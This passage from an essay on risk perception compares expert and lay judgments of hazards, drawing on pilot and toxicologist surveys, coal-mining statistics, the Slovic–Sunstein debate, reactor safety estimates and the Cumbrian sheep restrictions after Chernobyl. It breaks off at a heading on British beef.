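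Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. The pilots had flown for 2,412 hours on average and the trainees for 55. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, so sex and education could not explain any difference between the groups, though age could, because the pilots were about 34 and the trainees about 23.

The pilots and trainees rated how risky 13 kinds of incident were, from 0 to 100. The pilots gave significantly lower ratings than the trainees to five of them, including lightning strikes (48.5 against 68.9) and birdstrikes (30.3 against 46.3), neither of which had caused any of the incidents on record. The correlation between ratings and real frequencies averaged 0.29 for the pilots and −0.04 for the trainees.

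This is better evidence for expertise than the underwriters provided, though 0.29 is still low. One reason is that the pilots seem to have considered severity as well as frequency. Among equally frequent incidents, they gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill someone (a correlation of 0.43). Thomson and colleagues calculated this only for the pilots. The trainees may also have considered severity, in which case their score of −0.04 understates what they knew about frequency. The frequencies are also rough. The published percentages seem to come from only about 81 incidents, so a few more accidents could have changed the order.

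Rowe and Wright's conclusion still mostly holds, but there is now some evidence that experts are more accurate, at least when they judge familiar dangers and someone regularly shows them what went wrong. The underwriters' small advantage suggests that professional experience without such feedback adds much less. We can infer little from either study about experts on radioactive waste, who will never see how a storage site performs over thousands of years.

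The pilots also said what they would do in five situations. In one, they could overload a helicopter to rescue four more injured people as night fell. In another, they could fly low to greet some young people on holiday. Pilots with more flying hours chose the riskier option more often (a correlation of 0.42), and Thomson and colleagues suspect overconfidence is the reason. But accident records can't show how much extra danger a crew should accept to save four people. A pilot could estimate the chance of a crash perfectly and still make the wrong choice, or one that other reasonable people would reject.

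### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists often have to estimate a chemical's harm to people from experiments on rats and mice, which leaves a lot of room for judgment. The American survey that Neil and colleagues summarise, which Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published in full in 1992, found an affiliation bias. Toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did.

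The difference was clearest for the statement that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a 1993 survey of 150 Canadian toxicologists by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, only 22% of those in industry agreed, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government employees. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put similar questions to 312 British toxicologists in *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996). Both follow-ups also included a more general statement, that the way an animal reacts to a chemical reliably predicts how a human would react. The table shows how many people agreed with each statement.

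| Group | Animals' reactions reliably predict humans' | Cancer in animals makes cancer in humans reasonably sure |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: industry toxicologists | 68.2% | 42.1% |
| Canada: academic toxicologists | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| Canada: government toxicologists | 68.4% | 56.4% |
| Canada: general public | 60.3% | 82.3% |
| Britain: industry toxicologists | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Britain: academic toxicologists | 36.9% | 39.3% |
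| Britain: government toxicologists | 50.0% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists in Canada trusted animal tests in general about as much as their colleagues did, and those in Britain trusted them more than academics did. But when a test had found cancer, their agreement was 26 points lower in Canada and 22 points lower in Britain. Among Canadian academics and government employees the drop was 12 or 13 points, and British academics became slightly more trusting. This looks suspicious, because a test that finds cancer costs a chemical company money.

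There is also a scientific reason to be more sceptical of these results. Laboratories often give animals very large doses, which can cause cancers that smaller doses would not. Of the British toxicologists, 85.5% agreed that animal studies overestimate the risk to humans for this reason. A toxicologist who believes this should trust a test less when it finds cancer, whoever employs them. Industry toxicologists do more product testing than academics, so they may be more familiar with the problem.

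The toxicologists differed in more than their employers. In Britain, women made up 38.1% of the academics but 22.9% of the industry toxicologists, and women were more likely to agree that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will also cause it in humans. People who were already relaxed about chemicals may also have been more willing to work for a company that makes them. The evidence for affiliation bias therefore has the same weakness that Rowe and Wright found in the comparisons of experts with the public. Slovic and his colleagues acknowledged in both follow-ups that they could not separate the possible causes.

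Sunstein replies that toxicologists differ far more from the public than they do from each other. The Canadian figures mostly support this. On the question about cancer, the public was 24 points away from the closest group of toxicologists, while no two groups of toxicologists were more than about 16 points apart. The public and the toxicologists as a whole differed by more than 20 points on 17 of the 26 statements that both considered. The American survey supports Sunstein less, because industry and government toxicologists there were about 31 points apart on the cancer question, as far apart as Canadian toxicologists and the Canadian public were.

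Much of the public's disagreement with toxicologists was about facts. Fewer than a quarter of people in an American national sample recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical doesn't make someone likely to get cancer, since the danger depends on the dose. Of the British toxicologists, 90.7% rejected the idea that anyone exposed to such a chemical will probably get cancer one day. The error reading is clearly right about this, but Sunstein's reply doesn't show that the experts' judgments are free of values, because people in the same profession can share values as well as knowledge.

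Slovic and colleagues found some signs of this in Canada when they gave all the toxicologists the same evidence. They described the results of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight people gave the same four answers as the majority of an official American panel. Those who judged the evidence to be stronger were more likely to be women and to think nuclear power was a high risk to society. Together, the four best predictors accounted for about 16% of the variation in the toxicologists' answers.

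A person's opinion of nuclear power is not evidence of whether a chemical gives rats tumours, but that opinion and their judgment of the chemical may both depend on how much evidence they want before calling something dangerous. The toxicologists had to choose between categories such as "some evidence" and "equivocal evidence", and they could reasonably draw the line in different places. Someone who thinks missing a harmful chemical is worse than banning a harmless one has a reason to accept weaker evidence, and data from rats can't show which mistake is worse.

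The toxicologists also assessed a compound used in rubber that can end up in the teats of babies' bottles. In Canada, 68.7% of them thought its risk was low to moderate, but only 24.6% said it was acceptable in the teats, while 48.7% said it was not. They needed more than a rough estimate of the risk's size to judge whether parents should have to accept it.

Many toxicologists recognised that their work involves values. In the British survey, 63.5% agreed that risk is a subjective construct that combines technical assumptions with personal and social values. Yet 60.9% agreed that risk assessment is an objective scientific process, so at least 24% must have agreed with both. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because choosing which quantity to calculate can require a value judgment even if the calculation itself is objective.

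### Did coal mining become safer?

Slovic has used American coal mining as an example of such a choice. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths among miners fell considerably per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner employed. This can happen when machines allow fewer miners to dig the same amount. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Before the machines | After the machines |
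|---|---|---|
| Coal mined in a year | 1 million tons | 1 million tons |
| Miners | 1,000 | 400 |
| Accidental deaths in a year | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths per million tons | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 2 | 2.5 |

The two measures are related by a simple equation:

deaths per miner = deaths per ton × tons per miner

Deaths per ton halved, but each miner now digs 2.5 times as much coal, so deaths per miner rose by 25% (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25).

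Coal mining now kills one person per million tons mined instead of two, so a government that wants coal may well say that mining has become safer. But each remaining miner is in more danger than before, and could just as fairly say that mining has become less safe. They can agree on every number and still disagree about safety. More accurate records would make both death rates more accurate, but would not show which one matters more.

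Some decisions determine which measure to use. Deaths per ton is more useful for comparing coal with other fuels, and deaths per miner for deciding whether to take a job in the mine. But many decisions affect both the country and the miners, and then choosing a measure requires a value judgment. Suppose a regulator could make the company use slower machines, which would reduce the danger to each miner but require the company to hire more of them. Total deaths might then rise. Even after publishing both figures, the regulator would have to decide whether it is more important to keep down the total or to protect each worker from a high risk.

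Measuring risk by expected fatalities also involves a choice of this kind, because it counts every death equally. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people a year who would each have lived another five years, and another kills 40 who would each have lived another 60. The first hazard's victims lose 500 years of life in total, and the second's lose 2,400. An agency that counts deaths would deal with the first hazard first, while one that counts years of life would start with the second. Some people think it is unfair to give an old person's death less weight, while others think it is worse to die at 20 than at 80. Medical statistics can show how many years each victim lost, but not which of these views is right.

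Bostrom quotes the observation that how people define risk can affect policy debates, resource allocation and the distribution of power. The mining company can truthfully advertise that deaths per ton have fallen, while a union truthfully complains that deaths per miner have risen. An adviser, human or AI, who gives people only one of these figures can lead them to a conclusion about safety without telling them anything false.

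## Do dread, control and fairness express values or mistaken beliefs?

Slovic came to think that experts and the public have "rival rationalities", and that each side should respect the other's insights. On this view, dread, control and fairness are legitimate concerns that experts leave out when they focus on deaths.

In *The Laws of Fear* (Harvard Law Review, 2002), Sunstein reviewed Slovic's collected papers and disputed this conclusion. Sunstein accepts that people care about more than the number of deaths, and thinks it reasonable to pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause unusual suffering or mainly threaten children. But Sunstein argues that Slovic's ratings can't show how much of the gap comes from such values and how much from factual mistakes, and suspects that mistakes explain most of it.

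### Do the ratings explain the fear?

The researchers in Slovic's studies supplied the scales for control and fairness, and participants filled them in without having raised either concern themselves. Sunstein argues that people tend to rate whatever already frightens them badly on every scale, so the ratings may result from the fear instead of causing it. For example, someone might fear pesticides simply because they think pesticides kill a lot of people.

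People aren't always good at explaining their own judgments either. In one experiment that Sunstein cites, people chose between two identical items of clothing. Most took the one on the left, apparently because of its position, and then praised its texture or colour. Someone might similarly blame a lack of control for a fear that has another source. But the experiment shows only that people can invent a reason when they have no real one, and the neighbours of a waste site may well have real reasons for their fear.

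Sunstein also points to hazards whose rankings the characteristics do not seem to explain. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th, although both are voluntary. Beliefs about deaths explain the gap better, since people probably thought that smoking kills many and marijuana few. Slovic can accept this example, because the value reading doesn't require people to ignore deaths. The public was also right about smoking, so the example doesn't show public error. The rankings of pesticides (7th) and food preservatives (35th) are harder for Slovic to explain, because shoppers have about as much control over one as over the other.

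In *Rating the Risks*, experts were much calmer about nuclear power than the public, yet rated it similarly on control, choice and potential for catastrophe. This makes it less likely that the public's bad ratings came from fear alone, since the experts should then have given better ones. But the agreement doesn't show that the public feared nuclear power *because of* these characteristics.

Ratings are also hard to translate into numerical estimates of risk. Slovic found that white American men rated almost every hazard as less risky than white women and non-white men and women did, mainly because about 30% of the white men gave very low ratings. Sunstein notes that we can't tell from the ratings whether those men expected fewer people to be harmed. If two people both think a hazard gives them a one-in-a-million chance of dying, one may rate it 1 on a seven-point scale and the other 5.

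### What do people mean by dread and control?

Saying that people dread a hazard may just be another way of saying that they fear it. If so, dread doesn't explain why dreaded hazards get high risk scores. Sunstein adds that people do not dread attacks by Martians, so by dread they may partly mean that the harm is reasonably likely. One of Slovic's scales treated "common" and "dread" as opposites, although cancer is both common and dreaded.

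Sunstein suggests a more useful definition of a dreaded risk, as one that involves great pain and suffering before death. If two hazards each kill 100 people a year, one instantly and the other after months of pain, their expected fatalities are the same. But someone who would rather prevent the second is not mistaken, because it does more harm.

Sunstein cites findings that people would pay significantly more to avoid deaths from cancer than to avoid deaths from heart disease or sudden, unexpected deaths. This dread premium could reflect the suffering that cancer causes, but people might also pay more because they think they are more likely to get cancer. A survey can rule this out only by telling people to assume the same chance of dying from each cause. Sunstein also notes that Slovic's data do not show that people had suffering in mind when they rated dread.

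Voluntariness has similar problems. Many smokers try to quit and can't, and shoppers can often buy food grown without pesticides, so smoking is not clearly a voluntary risk, nor is eating pesticides clearly an involuntary one. People can choose not to fly, yet they rate flying as much less controllable than cycling. Instead of asking whether a risk is voluntary, Sunstein proposes asking whether the people exposed know about it and how much they would have to give up to avoid it.

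These questions help to separate mistakes from values. Someone who calls pesticides unavoidable because they don't know that pesticide-free food exists is mistaken. Someone who knows about the food but can't afford it isn't mistaken, and may reasonably want the government to do more about pesticides than about an equally deadly hazard that they could avoid for free. Both people would rate pesticides as equally involuntary, so the rating alone doesn't show whether a person is mistaken.

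The political scientist Howard Margolis is more sceptical. In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, he argues that "voluntary" in these studies only ever means "seems voluntary". Driving seems voluntary, but most people can't manage without a car, and nobody chooses to meet a drunk driver. Drivers resisted seat belts for a generation, although airline passengers never objected to them. Margolis concludes that people can use perceived voluntariness to justify any reaction, from ignoring a serious danger to fearing one that doesn't exist.

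### Seeing the danger but not the benefit

Margolis's own explanation is that people often notice only one side of a decision. A sensible decision weighs the downsides of a precaution against the danger of going without it, and there is nearly always some of each. People who see only the danger think "better safe than sorry" and demand action, while people who see only the benefit of taking the risk think "nothing ventured, nothing gained" and find the regulators fussy. Sunstein finds this account persuasive and thinks that experts usually see both sides.

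This account explains disagreements in both directions. People used to worry less than experts did about smoking and going without seat belts, where the pleasure or convenience was easy to see. They worry more than experts do about pesticides, whose benefits are hard to see in a shop. It may also explain why X-rays worry people so little, since patients know what an X-ray is for.

Margolis contrasts this with a published list of 19 factors that researchers had linked to public concern, including dread, fairness, trust and effects on children. Margolis thinks the list is long enough to explain anything. Identifiable victims increase concern, but if nobody can identify the victims, the concern can be attributed to uncertainty or delayed effects, which are also on the list. Some of the factors also seem odd as reasons for concern. Delayed effects supposedly make a risk more worrying, yet few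 people would rather learn tomorrow that they have cancer than learn it in 20 years.

The list does not include the number of people a hazard is likely to harm. Margolis finds this bizarre, because the first thing worried people say about a hazard is that it is dangerous. But researchers in the psychometric paradigm often measured deaths separately from the other characteristics, which may be why deaths are missing. In *Rating the Risks*, lay people did tend to give higher risk scores to the hazards that killed more people. Margolis has a stronger case on radiation and chemicals, where Slovic also reported little relationship between the experts' assessments and the public's.

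Distrust of an agency could explain why people don't believe it when it says that nuclear waste is safe. Margolis suggests that the disbelief may come first, and that people distrust the agency because they can't believe what it tells them. Polls in the decades before 1997 showed trust in government and companies falling while trust in doctors and scientists stayed high. Yet reassurance from panels of eminent doctors and scientists had little effect on the disputes where experts and the public disagreed most. This suggests that people had trouble believing the message, though they may also have suspected that an agency had picked the panel.

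Outside environmental disputes, people readily follow experts. Margolis told The University of Chicago Magazine that people who find a lump in their chest go to a doctor and wouldn't think of taking a vote among their friends. Margolis therefore sees environmental disputes as exceptions that need a special explanation.

The best-known example is asbestos in New York's schools. Parents at first demanded its removal, although experts thought the risk was very small. According to Sunstein's summary of the case, the parents changed their minds when they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks. Once they saw this drawback as well as the danger, they agreed with the experts that the risk was worth accepting.

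The case supports Margolis's claim that people can overlook the drawbacks of a precaution. But it doesn't show that the parents misjudged the size of the risk. A parent could have believed that asbestos was a tiny danger and reasonably wanted it removed while removal seemed to have no drawbacks. When removal meant losing several weeks of school, the same parent could reasonably decide against it without changing any belief about asbestos or caring less about children's safety. The reversal also doesn't show that the parents didn't care about control or fairness, since people give up things they value when keeping them requires too great a sacrifice.

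### Judging risk and benefit from one feeling

Sunstein finds further support for Margolis in one of Slovic's own results. The riskier people think a technology is, the less benefit they tend to see in it. This is odd, because plenty of things are both useful and dangerous, but it would make sense if people usually saw only the risks or only the benefits.

Slovic's explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from one feeling about it. Slovic and colleagues tested this by giving people information about only one and then asking about the other. People who learned that a technology had large benefits came to think it was less risky, and those who learned that its risks were low came to think it was more beneficial.

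These experiments are a problem for the view that dread, control and fairness express values. Suppose someone learns that natural gas is a cheap way to heat a house, and then rates it as less dangerous. They have learned nothing about explosions, so the new rating is no better grounded than the old one. They also don't seem to have changed their mind about how much control or fairness matters. If risk ratings change this easily, we can't treat each one as a careful judgment about what makes a hazard bad.

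Some of the change could be reasonable. People may assume that engineers and regulators take more care over a technology that society depends on. Feelings can also respond to things that matter, as when residents are angry with a company that dumped chemicals near their homes. Sunstein points out that emotions usually depend on thoughts, so we need to know what a feeling was about before we can tell whether someone was wrong to be influenced by it.

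The affect heuristic also makes it harder to treat agreement with experts as a sign of understanding. Sunstein predicts that if people learned that apples and oranges would cost more without pesticides, they would think pesticides less risky. That might bring them closer to the experts' view, but for a bad reason, because the price of an apple is not evidence about whether the chemicals on it cause cancer.

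Other results are clearer examples of error. Sunstein cites a finding that people will pay more for flight insurance against losses from terrorism than for insurance against losses from any cause. The second policy also covers terrorism, so even a special horror of terrorism can't justify paying more for the first. People seem to be responding to the vivid picture that the word "terrorism" brings to mind.

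### How well do people estimate deaths?

Sunstein suggests testing the two readings by asking people how many deaths each hazard causes. If they give roughly the experts' figures and still disagree about the risk, they may well be giving weight to something other than deaths. If their figures are badly wrong and they rate as riskiest the hazards they think kill the most people, mistakes may explain the disagreement.

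Slovic wrote in 1987 that lay people can estimate annual deaths when asked, and that their estimates somewhat resemble the technical ones. Sunstein thinks the evidence shows large mistakes. Both relied on work that began with *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978).

In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters compared 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they chose the cause they thought killed more Americans and estimated how many times more. On average, the students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups usually did well when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the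 students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of deaths directly. As a starting point, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows some of the results. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

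| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate, given the motor vehicle figure | Average estimate, given the electrocution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 43,772 |
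| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Slovic's description and Sunstein's both fit these results. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the actual figures on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally. But the causes ranged from one death a year to more than 1.7 million, and Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that anyone who knows that botulism kills few people and cancer kills many will get a high correlation over such a range. That person can still make huge mistakes about particular causes. One group underestimated deaths from stroke by a factor of almost 20, and the other by a factor of about 44.

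Both groups thought that cancer killed about twice as many people as heart disease, when heart disease killed more than twice as many as cancer. A government that used their estimates to divide its medical research budget would put its two largest priorities in the wrong order.

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. When two causes were about equally common, people gave higher estimates for the more dramatic one. As the table shows, both groups' estimates for cancer and homicide were far below the actual figures. Sunstein lists these two among the causes that people overestimated, but this is true only in comparison with other causes that kill similar numbers.

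News coverage probably contributed to the second pattern. Lichtenstein and colleagues checked the local newspaper on 184 days and found that it reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Among equally common causes of death, people tended to give higher estimates for those the newspaper covered more. This fits the availability heuristic, in which people judge how frequent something is by how easily they can think of examples.

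Warning people about these influences did not help. The researchers showed one group the earlier participants' answers, explained how publicity and memorable examples can mislead, and asked for better answers. On average, 53.8% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% in a group given no explanation. But neither group saw the correct figures for the pairs they were judging, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have accepted those figures.

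People do make the factual mistakes that the error reading predicts. It is less clear that these mistakes explain the disagreement about nuclear power, which was not among the 41 causes of death. In *Rating the Risks*, the League members and the students estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than any of the other 29 hazards, but they still ranked it first for risk. A belief that it was killing many people every year therefore can't be the reason they ranked it first.

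Someone who favours the error reading could still reply that expected fatalities include rare disasters as well as ordinary years. Many participants believed that a nuclear disaster could kill more than 10,000 people. A disaster that killed 10,000 would add 1,000 deaths to the yearly average if it happened every ten years, but only one if it happened every 10,000 years. People who expected disasters to be common might therefore have ranked nuclear power first on expected fatalities alone. They would then disagree with the experts about how likely a disaster is, which estimates for an ordinary year would not reveal.

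### Holding the number of deaths fixed

Researchers can get around this problem by telling people how many deaths are at stake. In a matching question, people compare two safety programmes, and the researchers look for the numbers that make the two seem equally good. Suppose someone thinks that preventing 10 deaths on an underground railway is as good as preventing 15 on the roads. The premium for the railway deaths is then

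premium = (15 ÷ 10) − 1 = 0.5, or 50%.

People who accept these numbers can't place a premium on preventing railway deaths just because they overestimate how common those deaths are. In *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety*, Chilton, Covey and colleagues used questions of this kind in two studies to compare deaths on railways, in house fires and in fires in public places with deaths on the roads. They also asked people how they saw these risks, which helps show whether beliefs about a hazard affect the weight people give to its victims.

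Other studies ask people how much they would pay to be safer. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, explain how economists turn the answers into a value for preventing one death:

value of preventing one death = average payment ÷ reduction in each person's risk

If 100,000 people would pay an average of £20 each to reduce their risk of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

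Answers about money can mislead, however. A British survey in 1982, with 1,103 usable questionnaires, asked what people would pay for a car safety feature that reduced their yearly risk of dying. The average answer implied that preventing one death was worth £2.21 million when the feature reduced the risk by 2 in 100,000, but only £1.21 million when it reduced the risk by 5 in 100,000. These values correspond to average payments of about £44 and £61, so people would pay only about 1.4 times as much for 2.5 times the reduction in risk. Leaving aside those who would pay nothing, more than a third of the sample offered the same amount for either reduction.

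This could easily create a false premium. If a survey offered a small reduction in risk on trains and a large one on roads, people could seem to value train passengers' lives more when they had only given little thought to the size of the reduction. A fair comparison has to use the same reduction for both, or ask people to trade train deaths against road deaths.

The most relevant results on control come from the London Underground. After a fire at King's Cross station in 1987, the company that ran the Underground began to develop better ways of assessing safety projects. It commissioned a pilot study from the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes to test whether a survey could estimate how much passengers valued safety. *Towards a Willingness-to-Pay Based Value of Underground Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1994) describes the study.

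A later article, *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995), reports that people's answers justified a substantial premium for safety on the Underground compared with the roads. This premium seemed to come entirely from concerns about control, voluntariness and responsibility. The possibility that many people might die in one accident apparently added nothing.

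That last result is surprising, because the potential to kill many people at once is one of the characteristics on which nuclear power and X-rays differ most. It suggests that Sunstein and Margolis were right to be cautious about the ratings. People may give high risk scores to hazards that can cause disasters without thinking that 30 deaths in one accident are worse than 30 separate deaths. But railway accidents are small compared with the worst that people imagine from nuclear power. Someone might think 30 deaths are no worse for happening together, and still think it much worse for a disaster to kill everyone in a city than for the same number of people to die in different places.

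Further evidence that people care about responsibility comes from *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010), which reports two surveys, one face to face and one online. People gave more weight to preventing deaths caused by a failure of the rail system than to preventing deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour. Both kinds of death happen on the railway, so a general fear of trains can't explain the difference. People seem to think that a railway owes more protection to passengers who did nothing wrong. A critic could object that this discounts the lives of careless people, but that objection would be moral, and better accident statistics would not answer it.

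Fairness is harder to assess from these studies. It is partly about responsibility, but people can also object to making a town live beside a waste site it gains nothing from, even if nobody is careless and nobody dies. Questions about trains and roads don't test this concern. Margolis doubts that appeals to fairness always express people's ordinary morals. People usually think it selfish to insist on absolute protection of one's own rights, but Margolis finds that they often reverse this judgment in disputes about risk.

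A more basic objection to sorting people's judgments into values and mistakes is that values may affect which facts people believe. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied to Sunstein that cultural outlooks pervade judgments of risk, including those of experts. Specifying the number of deaths in a survey question only partly removes this influence, because people who distrust a technology may not accept the number.

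The evidence that judgments of risk express values is strongest for control, voluntariness and responsibility, and weakest for the size of an accident. People who pay more to avoid cancer deaths may also be weighing the suffering before death, which would be a reasonable form of dread. But even genuine values can have too small an effect to explain why the public and the experts disagree.

We can estimate how large the premium would have to be in the EPA case. By the agency's estimates, indoor radon caused about 5 to 20 times as many cancer cases as inactive hazardous waste sites. Someone who accepts this and still thinks the waste sites do more harm must count each case they cause as at least that many times as bad as a case caused by radon. Dread of cancer can't explain this difference, because both hazards cause cancer. Control, responsibility and fairness could, but with a premium of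 50% or even 100%, radon would still do much more harm. To explain the whole gap by values, one would have to show that people hold much larger premiums than these, or argue that they weren't comparing total harm at all. They may have been thinking of the families living closest to the waste, or of which problem a government should fix when householders can deal with radon themselves.

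## Where events gave a verdict, which side had been right?

Surveys can separate values from mistakes only up to a point. In a few disputes, though, later events showed who had the facts right.

### Reactor accidents

By 1975 the United States had about 50 commercial reactors, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity. Engineers had no such accidents to count, so they had to calculate the danger. A team of about 60 people under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years on the calculations, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

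The team started from a possible first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They combined the chances of each step to get the chance that the sequence would melt the reactor's core. They estimated one core melt per reactor every 20,000 years and expected most core melts to kill nobody. In the worst accident they calculated, 3,300 people would die within about a year.

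*Rating the Risks* compared this with lay estimates. Participants had estimated how many people nuclear power kills in an ordinary year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. For over a quarter of participants, multiplying the two gave 100,000 deaths or more. Slovic and colleagues also reported that the odds against a 3,300-death accident in a year with 100 reactors were about 2,000,000 to 1. Rasmussen's published study implies longer odds, about 10,000,000 to 1, because it put the chance at one in a billion per reactor per year.

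The two sides were estimating somewhat different things. These answers did not include how likely a disastrous year was, so someone could expect 100,000 deaths in such a year and still agree that it would almost never come. Participants may also have counted cancers that appear decades later, which the figure of 3,300 leaves out. For a less severe accident, with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year, Rasmussen's team expected about 170 extra cancers a year, which would come to about 5,000 over 30 years.

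In 1977 the Commission asked seven specialists, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had thought its probabilities were right to within a factor of about five, but the reviewers were sure that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The consulting firm Science Applications, Inc., in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, defended the study and argued that its estimates of risk were probably 12 times too high, but also found its range of error too narrow by a factor of 13.

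One of the reviewers' main complaints was about common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the reactor loses all its cooling once in 10 million years (1,000 × 100 × 100). But if half of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood, both pumps fail about one time in 200. The reactor then loses its cooling about once in 200,000 years, or 50 times as often.

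The first serious accident came six months after the review, in March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radioactivity got out, and there were no known deaths. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission was neglecting these dangers. But on the team's figures, there was only about a 1% chance of a core melt at any of the country's 60 or so reactors between the study's publication and the accident.

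In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The American study did not cover reactors of that type. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and most estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from several thousand to several tens of thousands.

The study did cover the type of reactor that melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011. An earthquake cut off outside power to the three reactors and a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, the kind of common-cause failure that had worried the reviewers. Rasmussen's team had concluded that earthquakes added very little to the overall risk, but Lewis and colleagues had been unconvinced. Radiation killed nobody promptly at Fukushima, though the evacuation and its after-effects killed more than 2,000 people. The authorities ordered the evacuation of more than 400 square miles, compared with 290 in the largest accident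 that Rasmussen's team had calculated for a single reactor.

By then the world's commercial reactors had run for a total of roughly 14,500 years. At one core melt every 20,000 years, we would expect 0.7 core melts, but there had been three. Three accidents at very different reactors are too few to measure the rate, but the experts had probably been too optimistic about how often cores melt. Their estimates of deaths were much better, since no accident has come close to killing 100,000 people, even by most estimates that include later cancers.

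However, the worst possible accident has not happened, so the record can't show how many people it would kill. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, has published worst-case figures for individual American plants. The figure for Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania is 19,000 early deaths, nearly six times the highest number in the 1975 study.

### Sheep farmers in Cumbria

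Chernobyl also led to a dispute in which lay people knew things that the experts did not. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the accident onto British hills. Officials found 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram in lamb from Cumbria, in north-west England, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June, after weeks of reassuring the public, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, which it expected to last three weeks.

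The reasoning was simple. A lamb gets rid of about half the caesium in its body every 12 days, so after 21 days a lamb that started at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram should have had about

1,500 × (1/2)^(21/12) ≈ 450

This is well below the limit, but the calculation works only if the lamb eats no more caesium. Government scientists assumed that the soil would bind the caesium before new grass could absorb it, as lowland clay does. The peaty soil of the hills does not bind it, so the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating it. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that the restrictions at first affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep. The government lifted the last of them in June 2012, after 26 years.

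The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers about the scientists' advice. Anyone who knew hill farming could see that some of it was useless. Scientists told farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but there is so little of it that the lambs would have stripped it within days. In one experiment, scientists tested sheep grazing on fenced plots spread with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

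The farmers could not tell from their knowledge of sheep and pasture how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known this and had warned the government at the time. If so, the three-week forecast resulted partly from the government listening to the wrong experts.

Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear plant, rather than from Chernobyl. Scientists replied that they could distinguish the two sources by the ratio of two forms of caesium, about two to one for Chernobyl and ten to one for Sellafield. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. So the farmers who thought some of the contamination was older were right, but those who thought none of it came from Chernobyl were wrong. When Wynne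 asked farmers why they doubted the scientists, many talked about the secrecy surrounding the fire. This secrecy was a good reason not to take officials at their word, but weak evidence about where the caesium had come from.

The danger from eating the lamb turned out to be very low, at least in later years. After surveys in 2010 and 2011, Nisbet reports, consultants estimated that without restrictions even the more highly exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, about a fifth of the usual limit for the public. For most of the 26 years, the government had relied on a limit for radioactivity in the meat instead of estimating the dose people would get from eating it. The farmers therefore lived for years under restrictions that no longer did much for anyone's health.

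### Reassurance about British beef

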